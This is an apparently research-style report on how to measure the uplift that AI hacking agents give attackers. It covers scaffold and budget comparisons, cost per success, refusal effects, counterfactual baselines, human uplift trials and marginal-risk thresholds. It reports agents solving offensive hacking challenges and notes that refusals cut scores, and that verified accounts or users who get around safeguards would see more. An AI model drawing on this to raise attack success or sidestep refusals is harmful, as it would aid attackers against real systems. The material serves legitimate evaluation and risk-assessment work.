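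| Equal money | The bill | Which side would a buyer with this budget choose? | Prices change, and the bill usually omits people's time |
| Equal time | Hours on the clock | Which side gets further before a deadline? | Parallel agents can do more work per hour, and speed depends on the provider |
| One shared scaffold | The software around the model | Which model is better in this scaffold? | The scaffold may suit one model better |
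| Best scaffold for each side | In principle, how well each side is elicited | What is the most that each model can do? | The answer depends on how hard people have looked, and the scaffolds may differ in tools and budgets |
| Equal tuning effort | Engineers' time | Which side does better after the same amount of work? | An hour's work may help one side more, and an old scaffold already contains years of work |
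| Full factorial design | Everything except the factor under study | How much does each factor matter, and do the factors interact? | The number of runs multiplies with every factor |
| Whole curves | Nothing in advance, since readers can compare the sides at any budget | At which budgets does each side win? | The runs are expensive, and the unit of budget can change the winner |

### When tokens and dollars give different winners

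Suppose a team runs one model in a plain loop and in a scaffold that divides the work among several helpers. The provider charges $2 per million tokens of new input, $0.20 for cached input and $10 for output. The loop resends the same transcript at every turn, so most of its input is cached. The helpers each start with fresh material and write more. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the costs are:

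| | Plain loop | Helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 9.0 million ($1.80) | 5.0 million ($1.00) |
| New input | 0.8 million ($1.60) | 4.0 million ($8.00) |
| Output | 0.2 million ($2.00) | 1.0 million ($10.00) |
| Total cost | $5.40 | $19.00 |
| Success rate | 40% | 46% |

With equal tokens, the scaffold with helpers has a success rate 6 percentage points higher than the plain loop's. At $5.40 per attempt, it can process only about 2.8 million tokens. If each halving of its tokens lowers its success rate by 6 points, the rate falls to 35%, which is 5 points below the plain loop's.

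In this example, the loop still outscores the helpers at a larger budget. For $19, it could process about 35 million tokens. If it gains 5 points per doubling of tokens, it reaches 49%, compared with 46% for the helpers.

The result with equal money also depends on token prices. If the provider charged the full $2 for cached input, the loop's 10 million tokens would cost $21.60. The same money would buy the helpers 7.7 million tokens and a success rate of about 44%, so they would win again. A report that compares scaffolds by cost therefore needs to state the prices and the token counts by type, so that readers can redo the calculation when prices change.

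Money is usually the better unit for an attacker who pays a provider by the token, but it is a worse fit for someone running an open-weight model on their own hardware, where the main resource used is processor time. Comparing scaffolds by elapsed time can give yet another result. In the web-hacking study by Bouchari and colleagues, the full team of agents cost about a third less per run than the single agent but took nearly three times as long.

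### A study that compares agents by cost

*Beyond Success Rate*, the July 2026 study of security agents, uses dollars as the common unit for its comparisons. In the offensive tests, each model ran in the same ReAct-style scaffold and made three attempts at each of 39 Cybench tasks, in most cases with a cap of $2.10 per attempt. The researchers then applied an $0.80 cap to the completed runs by counting any attempt that had exceeded it as a failure.

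| Model | Success with $0.80 cap | Success in full run | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% | 43.9% | 0.0 |

(The gains were calculated before rounding.)

The agents did not know about the cost caps, so a real $0.80 cap would probably have given much the same scores. The results are still weak evidence of how these agents would behave if told that money was short.

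The result for DeepSeek v4 Pro is zero because its original cap was $0.75, which left no spending above $0.80 to remove. The zero does not show that a larger budget would not help.

The unit used to cap the budget also affects the comparison. DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged 145 tool calls per attempt and Opus 4.8 averaged 24, yet a DeepSeek attempt cost about half as much. With equal spending, DeepSeek led by 20 points at the lower cap and 12 in the full runs. A cap on tool calls would have lowered DeepSeek's score far more than those of most other models, because it was still solving additional tasks after 800 calls, while most models had levelled off within about 50.

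Refusals had a larger effect than any of these budgets. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4%, far below the older GPT-5.5. It refused 106 of its 117 attempts and succeeded in the other 11. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and scored zero. The test ended each attempt at the first refusal, whereas a real user could rephrase the request or try again.

The researchers reran the GPT-5.6 models after their account passed an OpenAI verification check. Sol's score rose 78 points to 87.2%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 65.8% to 85.5%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's fell from 79.5% to 72.6%. The researchers do not attribute these changes to verification alone, because the date and OpenAI's servers may also have affected the scores. But all of Sol's earlier failures were refusals, so fewer refusals are by far the most likely reason for its rise.

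An evaluator could easily mistake a change like this for a scaffold effect. If a team tested Sol in an old scaffold before verification and in a new one afterwards, it could credit the new scaffold with an enormous gain even if the scaffold had no effect.

### Cost per success

Irregular's cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Because it includes the cost of failed attempts, it is useful for comparing a cheap agent that often fails with an expensive one that usually succeeds. Raising the cap stops improving this measure once the additional successes cost more than the average so far.

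DeepSeek v4 Flash had already passed that point on Cybench. With the $0.80 cap, its 117 attempts cost $30.43 and produced 89 successes, or about $0.34 per success. The full runs cost $48.88 and produced 101 successes, or about $0.48 per success. The 12 additional successes cost about $1.54 each.

(The "dollars per solve" figures in *Beyond Success Rate* are about three times as high as these. They divide the cost of all three rounds of attempts by the number of tasks solved in an average round, so readers shouldn't compare them directly with figures that use Irregular's definition.)

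A low cost per success can also mislead. Before verification, Sol's cost per success was about $0.14, the lowest of any model in the study, because its refusals cost almost nothing. GPT-5.5 cost about $0.39 per success but succeeded ten times as often. Evaluators need to report the success rate and the number of refusals alongside the cost.

When an agent never succeeds, the cost per success is undefined, but the failures still give a lower bound. If 100 attempts at $10 each all fail, the success rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence, so the cost per success is probably above $330. That would rule out an attack worth $100 to the attacker, but not one worth $10,000.

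### Fixing the attacker's budget

Wei and colleagues limit only the attacker's compute, to 8 hours on an H100 GPU, which cost less than $36, and let the attacker choose how to use that time.

The baseline is an open-weight model in its original scaffold, limited to 20 rounds of interaction. It succeeded in 58% of single attempts on 36 test exercises. A relative gain of more than 40% over this baseline means the attacker's success rate was above 81%.

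This comparison is deliberately unequal. The baseline is an average over single attempts, while an attacker whose target can be reset may spend the budget on many attempts at the same exercise. The gain therefore measures how much an attacker gets for $36 rather than how much better one scaffold is than another.

A risk assessment should often fix the attacker's budget but not the method, so that the evaluator doesn't have to guess which method attackers will choose. The difficulty is deciding what counts toward the budget. Wei and colleagues separate computing done before an attack from computing done during it, and the first kind can serve many attacks. Suppose an attacker spends 6 hours of an 8-hour computing budget improving an agent. That preparation takes up three quarters of the budget if there is one target, but comes to less than four minutes per target if there are 100. A budget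 is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator says whether it covers one target or a whole campaign.

The $36 also leaves out the attacker's own time and skill. But Wei and colleagues barred outside help that real attackers can use, such as web browsing or a stronger model. They chose a very small budget to show how little an attacker needs, so the gain does not estimate the most an attacker could achieve. For risk assessments, they recommend raising the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops improving, and publishing evidence that it has stopped.

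Contest organisers can also enforce equal budgets by giving every team the same allowance, as the US defence research agency DARPA did in its AI Cyber Challenge. This equalises what teams spend during the contest, but not how much engineering went into each entry beforehand.

### Tuning effort

Engineering time is one of the hardest things to equalise, and few researchers try. METR is unusually open about this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It ran ten of the twelve models it lists in the same basic scaffold, which prompts the model for one command at a time. It ran the other two, OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview, in different scaffolds because they seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback.

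The o1 scaffold did much more work per step. The model wrote a plan and six possible commands and scored each command twice, then the scaffold ran the one with the highest average score. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models, presumably these two, and less on the others.

METR had a good reason to use a different scaffold for o1 and o1-preview. In the basic scaffold, o1's score would have reflected its difficulty using tools as much as its ability to do the tasks. But the two models were among the newest in the study. If the extra tuning and computation raised their scores, the measured trend was steeper than it would have been with equal effort for every model. Running o1 in both scaffolds would show how much the trend changed.

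METR also developed its scaffolds on different tasks from those in its main test suite. Tuning on the test tasks raises the score without necessarily improving the agent, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls it one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The network recommends setting aside a few tasks for exploration and, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

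Those proportions work badly for small collections of hacking tasks. With 40 tasks, the final test would contain only 8 to 12, so each task would move the score by 8 to 12 points. METR's solution of tuning on a different collection is better when one is available.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to show how far elicitation can move a score. They ran 17 models in one simple scaffold, limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in that scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model scored 62.2%.

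The 29-point gap reflects more than tuning effort, because the best scaffolds typically also allow more computation or more tools, and many contain prompts written for the benchmark. The 62.2% therefore fairly measures what the public had managed to get out of the model on this benchmark, but the same engineering might do much better or worse elsewhere.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026, agents would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. On Cybench, the forecasts were 55% and 66%. They think the gap was smaller on Cybench because people had put far less work into scaffolds for it. If so, the "best scaffold for each side" rule is least informative for hacking evaluations, where it is most needed, because few people publish their best hacking scaffolds.

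An elicitation gap can also shrink as models change. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that the minimal mini-SWE-agent scores about 74% on SWE-bench Verified, well above what the best public scaffold got from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also cites a system that automatically improved a similarly bare scaffold and reached 71.9%. These results show that a simple scaffold is no longer necessarily a weak baseline, at least for software repairs. They may come from different models, though, so they don't show that the automatic improvement didn't help.

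### Compute-equivalent gain

A 10-point gain may be harder to achieve on one benchmark than on another. Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). It expresses an improvement as the extra training computation that would have had the same effect.

To calculate it, an evaluator measures the performance of a model trained with computation *C*, first without the improvement and then with it. The evaluator next estimates *C*′, the training computation at which a model without the improvement would match the higher score. The gain is

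*C*′ / *C*

Suppose a model scores 30% in a plain loop and 40% in a new scaffold. If a model from the same family needs four times the training computation to score 40% in the plain loop, the scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is 4.

This helps when comparing a scaffold with other ways of improving a model, such as fine-tuning, but it doesn't remove confounding. If the new scaffold used five times as many tokens as the plain loop, part of the fourfold gain comes from the extra tokens. Because *C* counts only training, two scaffolds with the same gain can also differ greatly in running cost.

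The estimate depends on the model family and scale used to make it, so a gain of 4 for a small model may not hold for a large one. A more basic obstacle is that developers no longer publish the training computation of most frontier models, so outside evaluators would have to guess *C*. Pimpale and colleagues had to base their forecasts on release dates for this reason.

### Testing every combination

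A full factorial design runs every combination of the factors under study, as Starace set out to do with scaffolds and models. It is the only rule in the table that shows directly whether a scaffold helps one model more than another. It also gets expensive quickly. Starace's design needed 6,255 runs, and adding two more conditions with two settings each, such as access to source code and a foothold inside the network, would quadruple that to 25,020. At about $10 per attempt, the average for AISI's long hacking runs, this would cost about $250,000.

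Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, came closer to this than most by varying models, scaffolds and benchmarks together. They made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 per run. Higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most of their comparisons, so an evaluator looking for a model's best score can't assume that the highest setting will produce it.

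The HAL leaderboard is better for comparing models than for comparing scaffolds. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) points out that each of the HAL benchmarks it analysed includes only two scaffolds. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had 101 agents built on 23 scaffolds, but its leaderboard lacked HAL's detailed cost records. Neither source is enough to compare many scaffolds at equal cost.

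Fair comparisons need to account for cost, because equal numbers of runs can cost very different amounts. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, the price of a single run of some HAL benchmarks varies by a factor of about a thousand, depending on the model, scaffold and token budget.

Evaluators who can't run every combination can choose the most useful ones. With capability curves, they don't need separate runs at each budget. For a comparison that a team has already run, the most valuable addition is usually a run of the old scaffold with the new scaffold's budget, information and permissions. This run isolates the scaffold's effect, at least under the new conditions. It exposed the error in the 40-task example at the beginning.

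### What a report has to disclose

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated benchmark tests. The guidance is voluntary and covers both language models and agents. NIST invited comments on the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's four principles for designing a test: comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimization.

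These principles can conflict. A shared scaffold makes models easier to compare, but getting the best performance from the models may require a different scaffold for each one. Documentation matters because readers can judge a compromise only if they know what it was. The draft recommends that evaluators document their settings and qualify their claims. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft treats internet access as a particularly consequential choice.

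Researchers at Princeton University want stronger guidance on repeated runs. They ran each task five times and found that models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways, some on the same tasks every time and others unpredictably. Average accuracy doesn't show this difference, which matters to an attacker who has only one chance.

To detect the confounders described so far, a reader needs to know at least the following about both sides of a comparison:

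- the exact model, its reasoning setting and the type of account used
- the scaffold's version, prompts and tools
- every limit on tokens, turns, time and money, how the evaluator counted tokens, and how many attempts hit each limit
- the tokens and money actually used, with the prices
- the number of attempts and the rule for turning them into a score
- what the agent knew and could reach at the start, including source code, logins and the internet
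- which safeguards were on and how often the model refused
- how much tuning each side received, on which tasks, and how many versions the team discarded
- whether the team reran the baseline or copied its score from an earlier paper

Most of this is easy to report, since evaluators already have the settings and logs. The exception is tuning effort, which people rarely record as they go. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends recording which settings evaluators tried, which they discarded and why. The network formally excludes agent tests from this guidance but notes that many of the practices apply to them.

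Disclosure is still inconsistent. Most of the sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked gave no token limit, and AISI said in March 2026 that only some organisations reported such limits. Standard logs can also miss important conditions. In *Beyond Success Rate*, the logs did not record whether OpenAI had verified the account, so the researchers had to add that themselves. Without it, nothing in the logged settings would have explained why the same model scored 9.4% in one run and 87.2% in another.

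## Uplift compared with what: choosing the counterfactual baseline

Even a fair comparison between two scaffolds doesn't show how much a new system helps an attacker, because the attacker may already have had a better option than either. Measuring that help requires a counterfactual baseline, which is what the attacker could have done without the new system.

For an actor *a*, let *V*₀(*a*) be the best success rate that *a* can reach without the new system, using any model, scaffold, conventional tool or hired help within reach. Let *V*₁(*a*) be the best rate once the new system joins those options. The uplift is

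*U*(*a*) = *V*₁(*a*) − *V*₀(*a*)

Money, time and skill must be the same in both terms. If an attempt with the new system costs $1,000, the baseline must allow $1,000 for the alternatives. Uplift in this sense can't be negative, because the new system adds an option without removing any.

### One set of scores, four answers

Suppose an older public model and a new one have these success rates on a set of attacks:

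| | Plain scaffold | Good toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Older public model | 10% | 30% |
| New model | 35% | 50% |

An evaluator could report any of four gains from the older model to the new one:

| Comparison | Gain in points | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| New model in plain scaffold, older model with toolkit | 5 | What does a toolkit user gain on release day, before anyone adapts the toolkit to the new model? |
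| New model with toolkit, older model with toolkit | 20 | What does the same user gain once the toolkit works with the new model? |
| New model in plain scaffold, older model in plain scaffold | 25 | What does someone who can't run the toolkit gain? |
| New model with toolkit, older model in plain scaffold | 40 | What do the new model and the toolkit add together? |

The gains of 5, 20 and 25 points are each the uplift for some actor. The 40 points are the new model's uplift only if the toolkit doesn't work with the older model or the actor couldn't have got the toolkit before. Otherwise the actor could already have gained 20 of those points by adding the toolkit to the older model.

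The person who can't run the toolkit gains more than the toolkit user (25 percentage points against 20) but remains less dangerous, with a final success rate of 35% against 50%. A limit on uplift and a limit on the final success rate could therefore lead to different decisions about the same model.

All four gains also leave out alternatives that don't involve AI. If a group's best alternative is to use its own staff and ordinary hacking tools, and it can reach 45% that way, the new model and the toolkit add only 5 points.

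### Six candidate baselines

The table below compares six common baselines with what three kinds of actor could achieve without the new system. A baseline that is too weak makes the uplift look larger than it is, and one that is too strong makes it look smaller.

| Baseline | Novice | Skilled criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Too weak, because anyone can use a chatbot | Too weak | Too weak, though its experts narrow the gap |
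| Tools of a fixed past year | Too weak, and more so each year | Too weak, and more so each year | Too weak, and more so each year |
| Today's public models | Close, if safeguards are on | Too weak alone | Too weak alone |
| Today's open-weight models in the best public scaffold | Too strong for anyone who can't set them up | Close, with conventional tools added | Too weak |
| Conventional security tools | Too weak, because they take skill to use | Too weak alone | Too weak alone |
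| Human experts | Too strong, because a novice can't hire them | Close, if the group employs some | Close, if they also have today's AI |

No row is right for all three actors, because *V*₀ depends on the actor. A single uplift figure for "attackers" therefore has no clear meaning. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) handles this by estimating a separate baseline for each attack scenario, which specifies a class of actor, a target and a method. However, its baselines assume no significant use of AI, which is no longer true of most attackers.

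Conventional tools matter most for the criminal group. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that skilled attackers already automate much of the search for software flaws. The paper mentions fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed input until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free framework for testing whether systems can be broken into. An evaluation that compares two AI agents and ignores these tools can credit the better agent with work that existing software already does.

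For a state, the number of successful attacks may be a better measure of uplift than the success rate. Suppose a government's hackers succeed against 90% of their targets but have too few staff to attack more than 10 a year. If a new agent lets them attack 100 a year at the same success rate, the uplift in success rate is zero, but successful attacks rise from 9 to 90 a year.

Expert scores are useful for judging whether a novice with AI has reached expert level, which is an important threshold. Uplift, however, is the novice's gain over what they would have scored without AI. If a novice goes from 2% to 40% with AI and experts score 50%, the uplift is 38 percentage points, even though the novice is still 10 points below the experts.

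### What control groups could use

In a human uplift study, the rules for the control group determine the baseline. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers with experience of such studies and found that these rules vary widely. Some studies limit the control group to internet search or other tools without AI, while others give it access to human experts or alternative software. Two studies of the same model could report different uplift because their control groups had different help.

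Three recent studies in biology and hacking all withheld AI from their control groups. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest laboratory trial, tested 153 participants with little laboratory experience over eight weeks on tasks modelling the steps needed to produce a virus.

The control group could use search engines, online textbooks, scientific databases and YouTube, and could read forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked email, messaging and AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The other group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

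In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the control group. The difference is far too small to be meaningful. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is good evidence that AI did not have a very large effect on these novices, but only weak evidence that it had no effect.

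*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used a similar control group, which could search the internet but not use AI. The novices answered questions and solved problems on a computer instead of working in a laboratory. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the controls. Since both studies used much the same baseline, it can't explain why this one found a large effect and the other a small one. The difference in tasks is a more likely reason, because a chatbot can supply an answer but can't do laboratory work for a novice.

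Their study also had an expert baseline. On three of the four question sets with expert scores, novices with AI did better than experts using the internet without AI. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and might have scored higher with a full day.

The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. This matters for the uplift formula because *V*₁ is the best an actor could achieve with the system, and a novice's best option may be to copy the model's answer. A trial measures how well people use AI now. One researcher Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that this is often confused with how well people would use AI after a few years of practice.

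### The same hacking challenges with an agent

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial on hacking, run at the research organisation RAND and commissioned by AISI. Half of the 157 participants could use leading models from 2025, and the control group had no AI. On the easiest of three attack sequences, AI raised the completion rate by 18 points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody in either group completed the harder sequences.

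Refusals slowed down half of the participants with AI, so the trial probably understates the uplift for someone who can get around the safeguards.

A few months later, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person intervened only when a process got stuck. In the earlier trial, participants worked with chatbots for up to eight hours.

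Newer models, an agent scaffold and the near absence of a human were all introduced at the same time, so the two studies can't show how much the scaffold contributed. Running the 2025 models in Claude Code would help separate the effects. One model also exploited progress that another had left behind on a target, so at least one of the attempts began with some of the work already done.

The practical conclusion doesn't depend on separating these effects. A new model that solves all the challenges would show a large uplift over the trial's control group, because almost nobody without AI finished the harder ones. Compared with Claude Code, which anyone could already use, its uplift in success rate would be zero. Both numbers would be correct, but a reader who saw only one could misjudge the release.

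Paskov and colleagues report suggestions from their interviews to describe the tools that the AI is displacing and to agree on standard sets of permitted tools for control groups. A standard set would make studies easier to compare, but someone would have to decide how often to update it.

### The argument for a moving baseline

*Marginal risk* is the risk that a system adds relative to some baseline. A moving baseline includes whatever models are available when a new one comes out, while a fixed baseline stays at a past date. The argument for moving it has three premises:

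1. A developer is responsible for the harm its release adds, not for all the harm that AI makes possible.
2. If attackers can already do something with existing systems, they will do it whether or not the new system comes out.
3. Safeguards are worth their cost only if they prevent harm that would not happen anyway.

If all three are true, a model no more capable than those already available needs no stronger safeguards than they have.

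Kapoor and colleagues made an influential case for measuring added risk. For example, a model that explains which pathogens cause pandemics adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia. They examined seven studies of how people might misuse open models and found that six lacked part of the analysis needed to show an increase in risk. In February 2024, they judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but they expected such judgements to change as models improved. They also cautioned that their method is not a complete guide to release decisions, partly because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks.

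*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies similar reasoning to current releases, recommending the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones and lighter checks for those well below them. But a closed model with strict safeguards or a short list of approved users may not be a real alternative for an attacker. An open model well below the closed frontier can still be the best one the attacker can get, and the framework's comparison would miss the uplift it provides.

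The second premise is also doubtful. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists conditions under which a company could match a competitor's weaker safeguards without increasing misuse. Attackers must know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The paper describes the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold.

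Suppose an open-weight model lets any criminal group that uses it succeed 40% of the time, but only 70% of groups know how to run it. The rest use older tools and succeed 20% of the time, so the average success rate is 34%. A company then releases an easy-to-use model with the same 40% success rate, and every group adopts it. The average rises by 6 points to 40%, even though a comparison of the two models shows no difference.

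An existing model may also become unavailable. The developer of a closed model can add safeguards or withdraw it, but nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it. If an open release matches a closed model that is later withdrawn, the release adds no harm at first but does after the withdrawal.

The first premise is a moral claim, and it is hard to defend when several developers could each cause the same harm. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each company could argue that its own precautions would not have prevented the disease, yet some courts would hold all five liable.

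A commenter on the forum post *marginal risk is bs* gives a numerical example. Each of three developers has an 80% chance of building a superintelligent system, and the first such system has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 89%. With only two developers it would be about 86%, so each developer adds less than 3 points if the other two are taken as given. The three contributions add up to less than a tenth of the total risk, which leaves the rest attributed to no developer.

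### Ten small steps

Even if every premise holds for each release, a moving baseline can let the total risk keep growing. Suppose the best public model lets an attacker succeed 10% of the time, and a rule requires extra safeguards for any release that adds more than 10 points. If ten successive releases add 5 points each, none of them requires extra safeguards, but the attacker's success rate rises to 60%.

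| Release | Success rate | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | – | – |
| 1 | 15% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 2 | 20% | 5 points | 10 points |
| 3 | 25% | 5 points | 15 points |
| 10 | 60% | 5 points | 50 points |

With the moving baseline, no release exceeds the limit, although together the releases add 50 points. With a baseline fixed at the starting level, the third release and every later one exceed the limit.

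This is often called the ratchet or "boiling frog" problem, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* treats it as the central concern about moving baselines. A developer can also exploit the rule by splitting one big improvement into several small releases. The total rises faster with more developers, and *marginal risk is bs* notes that ten companies each adding 1% in a month would together add 10%.

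A relative limit would be even looser. If each release may multiply the success rate by 1.5, ten releases can raise it from 1% to about 58%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth and calls it "a slippery slope" to base open releases on comparisons with earlier ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because the same percentage rise means many more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks. The 4.16-fold gain in the biology study needs the same caution, since a fourfold gain could mean a rise from 1% to 4% or from 20% to 80%.

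Small steps are also hard to detect. A human trial would need about 1,100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25%. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had 110 participants in total. Evaluators who test each model only against its predecessor could find no significant uplift ten times in a row while the success rate rose from 10% to 60%.

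Better scaffolds also raise the baseline. In the four-score example, publishing the toolkit raises the score an attacker can get with the older model from 10% to 30%, without any new model to assess. It also reduces the new model's apparent uplift in a plain scaffold from 25 points to 5, even though the danger has increased. If the baseline keeps moving, the toolkit's 20 points may never be included in any assessment.

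### Replies to the ratchet objection

Defenders of the moving baseline can reply that blocking the tenth release would not undo the first nine. Attackers would still succeed 55% of the time, and the public would lose whatever benefits the tenth model offered. This is a good argument for a single decision by a company whose choices don't affect other companies. It is much weaker as a rule for an industry. The nine earlier releases passed under the same rule, and if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all.

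Another reply is that defenders also improve. The 60% in the example assumes that targets stay the same, but companies may use the same models to find and fix their flaws first. Kapoor and colleagues include existing and new defences in their method for this reason, and Sperisen and colleagues note that tests without defenders omit this benefit. But better defences could justify a higher limit only once they appear in the measurements. One way to check is to rerun the attacks each year against targets with up-to-date protection.

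*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a rule in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This avoids the ratchet, because small increases in risk can't accumulate if no new system is allowed to add any. But a new train often replaces an old one, while old AI models can stay in use alongside new ones. Applied to hacking ability, the rule would also require safeguards on every release that made attackers even slightly more successful, unless better defences offset the increase.

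A limit on the rate of increase, which *marginal risk is bs* mentions as an option, would be less strict. Developers would gain nothing by splitting a release. With an industry-wide limit of 10 points a year, the ten releases would take at least five years. The total could still reach any level eventually, and someone would have to divide the yearly allowance among competing companies.

### Fixing the date

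A fixed-date baseline compares every release with the same starting point, so the baseline doesn't rise as new models come out. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for one threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Evaluators can then see the total uplift even if it builds up over many releases, and no company can lower the standard by releasing a dangerous model.

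The main objection to a fixed-date baseline is that it goes out of date, since an attacker in late 2026 would not otherwise be using 2021 tools. Suppose the best public model already gives a 60% success rate, and a company releases a weaker one that gives 40%. Measured against the fixed baseline of 10%, the weaker model appears to provide 30 percentage points of uplift, even though it may not help any attacker. Strict safeguards on it could inconvenience legitimate users without preventing any attacks.

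A fixed baseline also gets harder to test. Trial participants have learned from AI and grown used to working with it, so blocking AI for a few weeks doesn't make them comparable to people in 2021. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted occasionally using AI for help with the study. Excluding them didn't change the conclusions, but keeping a control group free of AI will probably get harder as more software includes it.

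These objections are strong if the fixed baseline is meant as a counterfactual, but weaker if it is a reference point for measuring the total. Climate scientists likewise compare temperatures with a pre-industrial average that nobody expects to return. An evaluator can subtract both baselines from the same new score, so reporting both takes little work beyond keeping the current one up to date. For the weaker model, the report would show 30 points above the fixed baseline and none above the best public model.

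The 30 points are then a reason to require safeguards, though the zero may be a reason to relax them. The company asking for the exception should have to show that attackers can use the stronger model in the best scaffold available to them, and that the new model adds nothing when they use both.

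## How thresholds in company policies and law treat scaffolds and baselines

A capability threshold can be absolute or relative. A system crosses an absolute threshold if it can do a particular task, such as breaking into a well-defended network, regardless of what attackers could do before. It crosses a relative threshold if it adds enough to what attackers could already do. In the notation for uplift, an absolute threshold is a minimum for *V*₁, the success rate with the new system, and a relative threshold is a minimum for *V*₁ − *V*₀.

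An absolute threshold doesn't use a baseline, so only the new system's test conditions matter. A small budget, a weak scaffold or refusals lower its score, and access that the attacker wouldn't have raises it. With a relative threshold, the same errors can affect both the new system's score and the baseline's, though they can cancel. If refusals lower both scores by 10 points, the measured gain is still correct, but the new system's own score is 10 points too low.

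### OpenAI's two kinds of threshold

OpenAI uses both kinds in its Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025. A model that reaches the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

| Category and level | What the model must be able to do | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
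| Biology and chemistry, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without a human | None |
| Cybersecurity, High | Remove "existing bottlenecks" to larger-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | No date given |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | None |
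| AI self-improvement, High | Help OpenAI's researchers as much as a good mid-career engineer for each of them would | The same researchers in 2024 |

The word "existing" makes OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity ambiguous. It could refer to the bottlenecks of April 2025 or to those that remain on the day of the test. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Under the second reading, a later model that is only as capable as that one would not meet the definition, because it removes no bottleneck that still exists.

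OpenAI's framework does use a dated baseline when deciding which categories of risk to track, including cybersecurity. The harm in each category must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at the same scale or cost without frontier AI, using the tools that existed at a given date. The framework gives 2021 as an example. This test does not determine whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

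AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High level for biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Fixing the baseline to a date doesn't settle how large the gain has to be. The critique also points out that AI could greatly increase what human hackers achieve before it automates their work, which a threshold requiring automation would miss.

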